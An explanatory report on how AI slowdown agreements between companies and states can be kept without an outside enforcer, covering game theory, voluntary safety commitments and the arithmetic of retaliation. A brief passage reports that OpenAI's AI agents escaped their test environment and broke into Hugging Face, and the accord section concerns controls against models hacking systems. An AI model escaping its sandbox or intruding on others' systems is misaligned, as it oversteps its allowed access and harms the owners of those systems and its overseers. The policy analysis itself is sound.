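# How multi-party AI agreements are kept when no one outside can enforce them

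## What it means to have no outside enforcer

In a multi-party AI agreement, several companies or states that build powerful AI promise one another to limit, slow or share some of that work. They might agree to cap the size of the systems they train, test systems before release, or limit how fast AI can build better AI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that by the end of July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking Washington to back an international framework for slowing development. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published a plan for doing so. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI also said AI needs to slow down.

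Each company or state that joins such an agreement is a *party* to it, and the parties together form a *coalition*. Every party has to ask what will make the others keep their word. A coalition with parties in both the United States and China has no *outside enforcer*, meaning a body with authority over all the parties that can force them to comply, as a court can with a private contract.

### A contract without the court

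Suppose a baker sells her shop and promises the buyer not to open another on the same street for five years. If she opens one after two years, the buyer can sue, and a judge will decide whether she broke the promise and what she owes him. American law defines a contract by this possibility. *Introduction to Contract Law* quotes the standard definition, a promise "for the breach of which the law gives a remedy". Besides awarding money, a court may forbid someone to break a duty of forbearance, which is a duty not to do something, under the *Restatement (2d) Sections on Specific Performance*. A promise to cap or slow AI development creates a duty of that sort.

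*A theory of self-enforcing agreements* (Telser, 1987) describes agreements that no court enforces. No third party decides whether someone broke the terms, sets damages, or separates a deliberate breach from an accident. A party that discovers a violation can only end the agreement. So each party weighs what it would gain by breaking the terms against the future benefits it would lose once the others found out and ended the agreement.

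Whether the baker keeps her promise then depends on how the buyer paid. If he paid the full price on the first day, he has nothing left to withhold, and she can open a new shop next door. If he pays in yearly instalments, she would lose the remaining payments by opening one, so she may well keep her promise even without a judge to enforce it. Theirs would then be a *self-enforcing agreement*, which each party keeps because doing so is in its own interest, given what the others will do. Breaking an agreement, openly or in secret, is called *defection*.

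### Who stands above the parties

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all American companies, so Congress could write a limit into law and the courts could enforce it against all three. But a government may decline to act, and American law may even obstruct an agreement between the companies. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back what they bring to market. In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, alleging an agreement to slow AI. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements, such as Amodei's that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one.

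AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law. The Trump administration sees the request as an attempt to keep competitors out, according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies, doubted the sincerity of companies that seek safety rules and antitrust exemptions at once, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) still treated the matter as open, asking a panel of contributors whether a joint slowdown is ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection. Until that question is settled, a company that sued a rival for breaking a slowdown pact would risk having the judge find the pact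 itself illegal.

Companies in different countries answer to different courts. They can agree in a contract to private arbitration, and a 1958 treaty, the New York Convention, requires courts in most countries, including China and the United States, to enforce the arbitrators' awards. But the treaty lets a court refuse to enforce an award that conflicts with its own country's public policy, and a government that wanted its national champion to keep racing could use that exception as an excuse.

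In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Jervis (1978) wrote that no authority above states can make and enforce international law, so a policy of restraint that pays off if others join in "may bring disaster if they do not". The International Court of Justice can rule only where the states in dispute accept its jurisdiction, and enforcement of its rulings falls to the UN Security Council, where both the United States and China hold a veto. Jervis added that leaders cannot bind their successors, a problem that mostly does not arise with private contracts. A government may sign an agreement in good faith, then lose the next election to a party that abandons it.

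### What the parties would limit

Many proposals focus on the *training run*, the long computation that produces an AI model. A developer starts with a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and feeds it text and other data while software repeatedly adjusts the parameters until the model predicts the data well. This work runs on specialised chips in large data centres. *Compute* is the computing power used for training, and engineers measure it in chips or in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as a multiplication. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the data. A model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of data would therefore take about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At the speeds developers get in practice, that would take roughly 9,500 years on one H100, a chip Nvidia announced in 2022,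 or five weeks on a hundred thousand of them.

Few organisations can buy a hundred thousand such chips, power them and hire people who know how to use them. Those that do, and build the most capable models of their time, are the *frontier developers*. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) expected the first project to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks) to be too expensive for anyone except rich states in control of AI laboratories, data centres and chip factories, which meant the United States with its allies, and possibly China. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) cited the same concentration of computing infrastructure and talent as their reason for modelling only two players. This concentration improves the prospects of an agreement, because a handful of parties can watch one another more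 easily than two hundred can. But it may not last, and Katzke and Futerman conceded that control would get harder if developers learned to spread a training run over scattered sites, or if better algorithms shrank the runs.

From here on, this report uses an invented example in which three frontier developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, agree not to carry out any training run above 10²⁷ FLOP for two years. That limit is about eight times the compute used in the run in the calculation above. Alder and Birch are American companies, and Cedar is Chinese. Alder is a little ahead of Birch, and Cedar is behind both.

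### Signing, complying, detecting, responding

People who argue about whether such a cap "would work" often mean different things. They may be asking whether the three parties will sign, whether they will comply, whether the others can tell if one doesn't, or what happens to a party that doesn't.

Before signing, the parties bargain over terms. Alder, which has the most chips, would like a high cap, while Cedar loses little from a low one because it could not do a much larger run anyway. Fearon (1998) argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that virtually every attempt at cooperation between states starts with this kind of bargaining, and that monitoring and enforcement come afterwards. But expectations about enforcement affect how states bargain. In his model, states that expect nobody to enforce the deal have no reason to bargain seriously, so they may hold out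 forever or concede everything at once with no intention of complying. If Cedar quickly agrees to concede a lot, that could therefore be a sign that it does not intend to keep the agreement.

Each party decides for itself whether to comply, using the calculation that Telser described. The others find out whether it complies through *verification*. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judged that states could verify limits on AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Amodei's plan also provides for verification by *embedded evaluators*, outside examiners who work inside an AI company with access like an employee's. According to ABC News, Anthropic committed to admitting such evaluators, and Altman said that OpenAI would follow.

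Verification does not settle how the parties respond to what they find. Say Birch learns that Cedar has finished a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Birch can protest, start a large run of its own, lobby Washington for sanctions, or do nothing. Whatever Birch does in response is *enforcement*, and Cedar will have considered it beforehand. If Cedar expects Birch to do nothing, even perfect verification gives it no reason to stop. A cap that nobody can verify can still be kept, because a party with no wish to exceed it will stay under it unwatched. But the others cannot know that this party is complying, and may defect out of fear.

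### Two games

How much an agreement must rely on verification and enforcement depends on what the parties want. Most of the argument over what they want draws on two scenarios from game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice.

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher developed the *prisoner's dilemma* in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Police question two suspects separately, and each can stay silent or betray the other. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, so both betray and end up worse off than if both had stayed silent. Alder and Birch face the same choice. If Birch keeps the cap, Alder gains by exceeding it and pulling ahead, and if Birch exceeds it, Alder must do the same or fall behind. Birch reasons the same way, so both exceed the cap, though both would have preferred that neither had. Reassurance does not help, because Alder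 does better by cheating even when it knows for certain that Birch will comply.

The *assurance game*, or stag hunt, goes back to Rousseau. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they will catch a stag. Any one of them can leave to chase a rabbit, and then the rest get nothing. Each hunter would rather have his share of the stag, so he deserts only if he suspects that someone else will. Jervis listed the grounds for suspicion: another hunter may not understand the situation, may act on impulse when a rabbit runs past, or may himself fear that a third will desert. Voicing these suspicions makes things worse, because it gives everyone a new reason to expect desertion.

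Applied to the cap, the rankings that Jervis gave for the two games differ only in their top two places.

| Outcome, as Alder sees it | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Alder exceeds the cap, Birch keeps it | best | second |
| Both keep the cap | second | best |
| Both exceed the cap | third | third |
| Alder keeps the cap, Birch exceeds it | worst | worst |

That swap changes what an agreement needs. In the assurance game, verification can be most of what is needed, since a party that trusts the others has no motive to cheat. Katzke and Futerman added that verification need not be perfect, because the more the parties prefer joint restraint to a race, the less confidence in one another they need. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, only a penalty or an arrangement that makes cheating impossible will keep the parties to the agreement.

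### Which game is AI?

Researchers and commentators disagree about whether AI development is a prisoner's dilemma. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) says it is, and ties the problem to the absence of third-party enforcement. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also began from that game for the United States and China, and found that the two would end up sabotaging each other. Katzke and Futerman reject that description, as do *Against racing to AGI* (2025) and a commentary in Fortune (2026). Some of the disagreement comes from using the term loosely. Axios called the situation "the classic prisoner's dilemma" on grounds that apply equally to a stag hunt: everyone might be safer slowing down together, but any laboratory that slows alone risks defeat.

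The main factor is how likely and how bad the parties think a disaster would be, compared with the prize for winning. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models this comparison for two countries that can each proceed carefully or accelerate. A country's expected gain from accelerating alone is the increase in its chance of being first, multiplied by the gap in value between coming first and coming second. If that gain exceeds the shared harm from the dangers that acceleration brings, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If the gain is smaller, the race is a coordination game of the stag-hunt type, where mutual caution and mutual racing are both stable.

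A forum essay, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, puts numbers on a similar model, in which a party that builds superintelligence alone either wins or causes a catastrophe for everyone. If the party thinks the catastrophe is exactly as bad as winning is good, it prefers joint restraint only when the chance of catastrophe is above 50 per cent. That threshold falls to 10 per cent if it thinks the catastrophe is nine times as bad, and to 1 per cent if it thinks it is ninety-nine times as bad. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reached a compatible result for two profit-seeking firms that adjust their speed continuously. Of their two basic patterns, racing and restraint, only racing is stable when the risk of disaster is low, both are stable in a middle range, and only restraint is stable when the risk is high.

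What the people in charge believe matters most, but none of these models measures it and public statements do not reveal it. When Amodei, Altman and Musk all favour a joint slowdown, they show at most that they prefer joint restraint to a joint race, as players do in both games. The important question is whether Alder would stay under the cap if it were sure that Birch and Cedar were doing so and that nobody could catch it cheating. Outsiders cannot observe the answer, and Alder's own directors might not agree on it.

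The three developers may not be playing the same game. Roussel and colleagues, who assumed a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe when a state races, found conditions in their model under which the front-runner prefers to pause but the laggard prefers to race because it sees a small chance to overtake. Alder could be in a stag hunt while Cedar is in a prisoner's dilemma, and one party tempted to defect is enough to make the others nervous. This is a reason to design an agreement for the prisoner's dilemma even if one doubts that it is the right model, since penalties that deter a tempted party will seldom drive away a willing one. However, the inspections needed to support those penalties might drive a willing party away if they expose too many secrets.

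Restraint is possible even in a prisoner's dilemma. Defection is the only rational choice when the parties play once. But if they expect to keep meeting indefinitely, Jervis noted, the game becomes much more like a stag hunt, because a party that cheats can lose the others' cooperation later.

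## What AI companies and governments have promised, and what they did

AI companies would lose little future cooperation by breaking the promises they have made so far. Typically, several companies make the same promise to a government, which sets no penalty for breaking it, and none of the companies agrees to withhold anything from one that does. A company that breaks its promise risks only its reputation with customers, employees, investors and the officials who might regulate it. That risk deters the company only if outsiders can tell that it broke the promise and someone it needs then treats it worse.

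### Eight commitments to the White House

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to *red-team* their models (deliberately attack them to find dangerous behaviour), to share what they learned about risks with governments and one another, and to guard unreleased *model weights*, the trained parameters that a thief could copy and run. The other commitments covered rewards for outsiders who report flaws, marks that identify AI-made images and sound, public reports on what models can do, and research on both the risks to society and society's greatest challenges.

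The July text applied only to models more powerful than any then released. It was meant to lapse once regulation covered the same issues. The White House appointed nobody to check whether the companies complied.

In 2025, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 companies on their commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the text into 30 yes-or-no items, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point only if its public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the item described. Two of the researchers scored every item separately and agreed 76 per cent of the time. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to the wording of the commitments. A promise to work on "protecting children", for example, could mean blocking abusive images or keeping young children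 away from chatbots.

The companies scored about 53 per cent on average. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, Anthropic scored 80, and Apple scored lowest with 13. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, had the six highest scores and averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 for the other companies.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 per cent, and eleven of them scored zero. They averaged 34 per cent on rewarding people who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which helps to sell the models, and Wang and colleagues attributed this reporting to market forces.

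Well over a year after most of the companies signed, a careful reader of everything they had published could confirm only about half of what they had promised. This doesn't show that they broke the other half, because the study measured what they disclosed, and except on public reporting they had never promised to disclose anything. A company with good security may prefer not to describe it, and some of the signatories build few models worth stealing. The scoring was also generous in places. Marking AI-made content had the highest average, 92 per cent, partly because half the companies make no image or audio models and got the points automatically. The researchers could not tell whether any company had changed its behaviour because it signed.

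### Seoul: a deadline that outsiders could check

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The twenty included firms from the United States, China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define the level of risk the company would consider intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

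Anyone can check whether a company has published a document by a given date. In March 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that twelve of the twenty signatories had published a safety framework, though the one from Elon Musk's xAI was still a draft. METR's list included none of the three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. The eight signatories without a framework faced no penalty.

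It is harder to judge whether a company then acts on its framework, because each company sets its own thresholds and runs most of the tests. Even a seemingly simple duty can lead to dispute. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published details of the safety tests only weeks later. Google answered that it was keeping its commitments, and no one had the authority to settle the dispute.

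### A promise to pause, and its removal

Anthropic had already made a promise of this kind on its own, in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. The policy defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic would pause training if capability ran ahead of the safeguards. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models". Anthropic set the thresholds itself and decided whether it had met them.

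A company could also rewrite its promises. Anthropic's published version history shows a series of revisions, most of them small. In May 2025, for example, the company widened the group of insiders its security standard did not have to stop, and eight days later it first applied that standard to a model. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0, which dropped the promise to pause. According to Firstpost, the company told reporters that it would "no longer abide by its commitment to pause", and cited stronger competition and the lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in making "unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

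Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), in effect from 2 April, centers on recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, and regular risk reports with provision for external review. An appendix lists commitments that depend on what competitors do.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments by changing the policy, and that some now put no value on any laboratory's safety promises. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post defending the change, conceded that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", meaning that it could not later back out, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A critic replied that Anthropic employees had described the policy in those terms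 more than a dozen times, and had said that outsiders should hold the company to it.

Anthropic changed its policy openly, and the policy had a version number, so readers could expect revisions. But the promise was supposed to matter most when keeping it required sacrifice, and Anthropic withdrew it to avoid that sacrifice. If Alder tells Birch that it will stay under the cap unless it changes its mind, Birch learns something about what Alder intends now but very little about what it will do in a year.

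OpenAI added a similar escape clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The clause allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to check first that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and to acknowledge the change publicly. This is a more honest promise than an unconditional one that the company would not keep. But it also means one developer's carelessness can lead another to loosen its rules.

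After giving up its promise to pause alone, Anthropic proposed in June 2026 that the leading companies work out a coordinated way to pause AI development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* (2026).

Companies sometimes hold back without having promised their rivals anything. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then paused parts of its frontier development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). It is much easier to convince a company to stop after it has had an accident of its own than with a forecast of danger.

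Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators is the only step in Amodei's September 2026 plan that already binds a company. The plan doesn't require anyone to slow down until rivals agree to the slowdown.

### A framework that outsiders could not read

Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the White House met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies in early August 2026 and agreed on a voluntary framework for frontier models. The government did not publish it. In a letter dated 9 September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocates asked President Trump to publish the framework and objected to a confidential process that gave the government priority access to frontier systems.

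Officials who know the secret terms could still act on a breach, but the public could not punish one, because customers and journalists cannot blame a company for breaking a rule they have never seen. Rivals that are not part of the agreement also cannot tell what the others have agreed to.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies publicly signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and on the same day he ordered federal agencies to use it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company leaders who signed: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon,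 which signed an earlier promise in 2023, did not sign this one, and neither did any Chinese developer.

The accord has four commitments, which originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and set some deadlines. The table combines the September text, as Mascellino describes it, with the deadlines that Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

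| Commitment of September 2026 | Date set in December |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment (whether they act as their developers intend) | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
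| An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that problems are fixed | Aim to hold a meeting on compliance by 31 January 2027 |

The controls must cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and companies should ensure that their models do not hack into systems or enter them in unintended ways. Mascellino links that last provision to a series of incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the six companies had already adopted several of the practices. Signing required little change from them in those areas, and it will be hard to credit the accord if they continue those practices.

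None of the four commitments limits what a company may build. That makes the accord much easier to keep than a cap on training runs, because a company that audits its models while its rivals do not loses some money and time but can probably still keep up with them. Good compliance with the accord would therefore be only weak evidence that the same six companies would keep a cap.

Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* found no announced means of enforcing the commitments. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with bad actors, but not the Federal Trade Commission, which polices broken promises to consumers.

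The external auditor is the main advance on 2023, when nobody had the job of checking. But each company hires its own auditor, who reports to a committee of that company's board. Suppose Alder signs on these terms, and its auditor tells the committee that the software meant to stop Alder's models from reaching the internet does not work. The committee may order a repair, but if it decides that the repair can wait until after the next release, the four commitments don't require anyone to tell Birch or the public. So the arrangement can help a company that wants to comply and is making mistakes, but it gives Birch little reason to trust Alder more than before.

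Hugging Face detected and contained an intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own tests, Fortune (2026) reported. Duball also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months earlier. An internal team that could report directly to the board might have got those concerns heard.

The task force is the closest thing the accord has to a supervisor. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission is a vice chair. When it began work in October, it told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The December dates suggest that it is following up. They also let outsiders check part of the accord, because from January anyone can ask Meta to name its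 auditor.

In the softer wording of the White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "aim" to hold the board meeting. Stan points out that the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work and that the pledges remain voluntary. In early December 2026 the first deadline was still weeks away, so there was no record of compliance to judge.

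### Promises by governments

Governments have promised one another much less. American and Chinese officials held a first formal dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and issued no joint statement. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country lets the other inspect its launch systems, so neither can verify that the other is complying. The agreement may hold anyway, because neither has an obvious reason to hand that decision to a machine. A cap on training runs would be less likely to hold, because a state might gain a great deal by secretly exceeding it.

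Governments' domestic rules for companies can also disappear. In October 2023 Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, a tenth of the cap in the Alder, Birch and Cedar agreement. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Wang and colleagues note that the voluntary commitments of 2023 remained in place after that because no one undid them. The revocation is an example of Jervis's problem of successors, which affects binding rules as much as promises.

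### What reputation is worth

Anthropic's dropped promise is the best available test of reputation as a sanction, because everybody could see what had changed. The reaction was harsh, but the visible harm to the company was small. By the end of September 2026 it had issued a prospectus for selling its shares to the public, and its chief executive was the most prominent advocate of slowing the race. It may have lost recruits or customers, but outsiders cannot measure that. The clearer damage is to the credibility of its later promises, and of other people's. Mowshowitz reported critics asking why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic could not.

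Critics conclude that promises like these need legal backing. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, called for "robust legal liability", regulation and a change in the race itself. Companies can already be sued over some conduct that the accord leaves to their conscience. After the Hugging Face intrusion, plaintiffs brought a class action against OpenAI under a California computer-fraud statute, and if they win, the company will have to pay. Wang and colleagues add that voluntary pledges can do harm by giving the impression that a company has acted when it has changed nothing. An accord that makes the industry look supervised may also make it easier for Trump to keep opposing federal AI legislation.

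The defence of voluntary measures is that companies and officials have to learn what works before anyone can write it into law. Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start", and its text allows that codifying the measures may eventually make sense. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considered the accord a positive step in many ways, but one that left questions open. Wang and colleagues, despite their criticism, accept that voluntary measures let companies try different methods and harmonise them across countries.

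California offers some evidence for this view. After companies had spent two years writing safety frameworks voluntarily, the state passed a law in 2025 that requires the largest frontier developers to publish one and follow it. The attorney general can seek up to a million dollars for each violation. Legislators probably could not have written this requirement in 2022, when no company had a framework to copy. But the law lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so it would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause.

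## When keeping a promise pays: retaliation, detection time and shifts in power

Anthropic lost little by dropping its promise, partly because no other company had agreed to respond if it did. Alder, Birch and Cedar could instead agree to a cap on training runs that each will follow only as long as the others do. If one cheated, the others would stop limiting their own runs. Whether this threat is enough to prevent cheating depends on how much the cheater gains before the others notice and how much it loses afterwards.

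### The arithmetic of retaliation

If we consider only Alder and Birch, we can measure what each month is worth to Alder on an arbitrary scale. If both comply, Alder gets R a month. If Alder secretly exceeds the cap while Birch complies, Alder gets T, the temptation payoff. If both exceed the cap, Alder gets P, the punishment payoff. In a prisoner's dilemma, T is larger than R, which is larger than P.

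Alder also cares less about later months than about this one, partly because it is impatient and partly because the agreement may collapse before then for some unrelated reason. The *discount factor* d, a number below 1, accounts for both. Alder values a payoff one month away at d times its face value, and a payoff L months away at d^L times its face value.

Suppose Birch follows a *grim trigger*, which means that it complies until it discovers a violation and then races for good. Discovery takes L months, the *detection lag*. Permanent compliance is worth R/(1 − d) to Alder. If it cheats, it collects T a month for L months and P a month after that, which comes to

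T(1 − d^L)/(1 − d) + d^L × P/(1 − d).

Compliance pays if this sum is no larger than R/(1 − d). Multiplying both by 1 − d and rearranging gives

d^L ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

Suppose Alder gets 5 a month while it cheats undetected (T), 3 while both sides comply (R) and 1 once Birch has caught it and retaliated (P), and its monthly discount factor (d) is 0.95. Complying is the better choice if d, raised to the number of months Birch takes to catch Alder, is at least (T − R)/(T − P), which here is 0.5. Since 0.95 to the 13th power is 0.513 and to the 14th is 0.488, Alder will comply if it expects Birch to catch it within 13 months. Complying is worth 60 to Alder, and cheating is worth about 41 if Birch takes six months to catch it.

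The longest tolerable lag is sensitive to these assumptions. It drops to five months if cheating brings 9 a month instead of 5. It drops to six months if d is 0.9, and grows to more than five years if d is 0.99. So a company that expects the agreement to collapse soon has much less reason to keep it, whatever its rivals threaten.

People don't necessarily calculate this way. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, had students and online workers play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a computer, and told them it would follow the grim trigger. The payoffs were 120, 75 and 30, and the computer responded in the next round, so by the formula above, cooperating was the better choice whenever the chance of another round was more than one half. Only 1 to 3 per cent of participants made the best choice in every round of every game. On average they cooperated too often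 in the first round. Many then defected partway through, apparently because they guessed that the game was about to end.

A company with lawyers and analysts would presumably do better than that, but the cap that Alder, Birch and Cedar agreed to ends after two years, and a known end date creates a problem even for parties that calculate perfectly. If Alder expects everyone to race after month 24 anyway, a late violation carries little penalty. With the payoffs above and a six-month lag, cheating is worthwhile from the eleventh month on, because fewer than nine months of punishment would remain. Birch can work this out too, so it has no reason to show restraint in the second year towards a party that it expects to cheat. Without restraint in the second year, the first is too short for the threat of punishment to deter cheating. The parties can avoid this unravelling if they expect to renew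 the cap, or if it ends on a condition whose date nobody can predict.

### A cheater that wins before anyone notices

So far Birch can always hurt Alder once it finds out. It could not if Alder had a *decisive lead*, an advantage so large that the others can no longer punish the party that holds it. Let h be the chance that Alder gains such a lead before discovery, and W what the lead is worth to Alder at that point. Compliance now requires

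T(1 − d^L)/(1 − d) + d^L × [hW + (1 − h)P/(1 − d)] ≤ R/(1 − d).

With a six-month lag and W at 200, the left side is about 41 + 132h and the right side is still 60, so compliance fails once h exceeds about 0.14. A W of 200 is a large prize, twice what Alder would earn by cheating forever undetected.

A longer detection lag makes cheating more attractive to Alder. At 12 months, even a 4 per cent chance of a decisive lead is enough to make cheating worthwhile. The longer lag also probably increases that chance, because Alder has twice as long to work towards the lead.

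Fudenberg and Koh examined the same problem for two firms that each see the other's new model only when it is released. A firm that speeds up in secret keeps whatever lead it built during the lag before its rival finds out, even after the rival starts racing too. The length of the lag matters when the risk of disaster is in a middle range, where racing and restraint are both stable. In that range, restraint can hold only if the lag is no longer than some critical length. At lower risk, restraint fails however short the lag is, and at higher risk it can hold with any lag. They concluded that firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress before release.

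### Punishing on doubtful evidence

The formulas assume that Birch eventually learns whether Cedar cheated. More likely, Birch would see ambiguous evidence, such as an unexpectedly good model from Cedar, and have to decide whether cheating or a clever idea explained it.

Cartels have the same difficulty. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models firms that agree to hold back output but can see only the market price. A low price might mean that a member is secretly selling more, or that customers are buying less. In the model, the firms cooperate until the price falls below a set level, compete freely for a while, and then return to cooperation. No firm actually cheats, so every price war follows an ordinary fall in demand, and the firms know this. They still have to compete freely when the price falls, because cheating would become profitable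 if they excused low prices.

Such mistakes quickly reduce the value of an agreement. Suppose Birch has a 2 per cent chance each month of wrongly concluding that Alder cheated, and responds with the grim trigger. The agreement is then worth about 49 to Alder instead of 60, even though everyone is honest. The chance of at least one false alarm in two years is 38 per cent. If each of the three parties independently faces the same monthly risk of being wrongly judged a cheat, the chance rises to 77 per cent.

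A temporary punishment would do less harm. With reliable evidence and a six-month lag, nine months of racing would be enough to deter Alder. The punishment would have to last longer if the evidence were unreliable, because an honest party would also risk being punished and so gain less from being honest.

But retaliation is harder to reverse in AI than in a cartel. Prices can return to their earlier level after a price war, but after nine months of racing, the parties have more capable models and know how to build them, so they can't return to the earlier frontier. A false alarm would therefore do more harm in AI than in most cartels, which is a good reason to answer weak evidence with a demand for an inspection and reserve racing for strong evidence.

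### Is a pause impossible?

Some critics think that none of this arithmetic applies to superintelligence. They argue that cooperation in repeated games depends on the game continuing, and that this game ends when one party wins. A lower discount factor can represent the risk that a game ends by chance, they say, but not a cheater who ends it on purpose and takes the prize. Since no party can rule out that a rival is secretly close to winning, they conclude that each party should race.

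*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) contains an earlier version of this argument. It describes two gunslingers who would both prefer peace to a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repetition can't help them keep the peace, however long they expect to live in the same town, because whoever is killed can't retaliate.

That is the case in which h is close to 1. The critics show that h is above zero for AI, a much weaker claim. In the example above, the agreement survives a 10 per cent chance that a cheater wins outright. Fearon doubted that the extreme case is common even in war. In July 1914 European leaders held strong views about the advantage of striking first, but they didn't reason that one side would always have to attack. He thought it more plausible that such advantages shrink the set of workable agreements and make other causes of war more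 dangerous.

A second reply is that the prize, W, could be negative if the winner cannot control what it built. Suppose winning is worth 200 to Alder if it keeps control and −200 if it loses control. If the chance of losing control is above about 39 per cent, W falls below 46, and Alder would not cheat even if it were certain to finish first. A worse catastrophe would lower that 39 per cent threshold, as it lowered the thresholds for preferring joint restraint.

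Roussel and colleagues modelled this possibility by letting the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence exceed the value of a safe win. When both states judge that cost to be high enough, each prefers to pause whatever the other does. Doubt about whether superintelligence is feasible also made pausing more attractive. They argued that opinion is moving in this direction, and cited a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans said superintelligence should not be developed until it is shown to be safe and controllable. The poll came from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. Two of the paper's contributors are affiliated with the institute, but a Reuters/Ipsos poll supported the finding.

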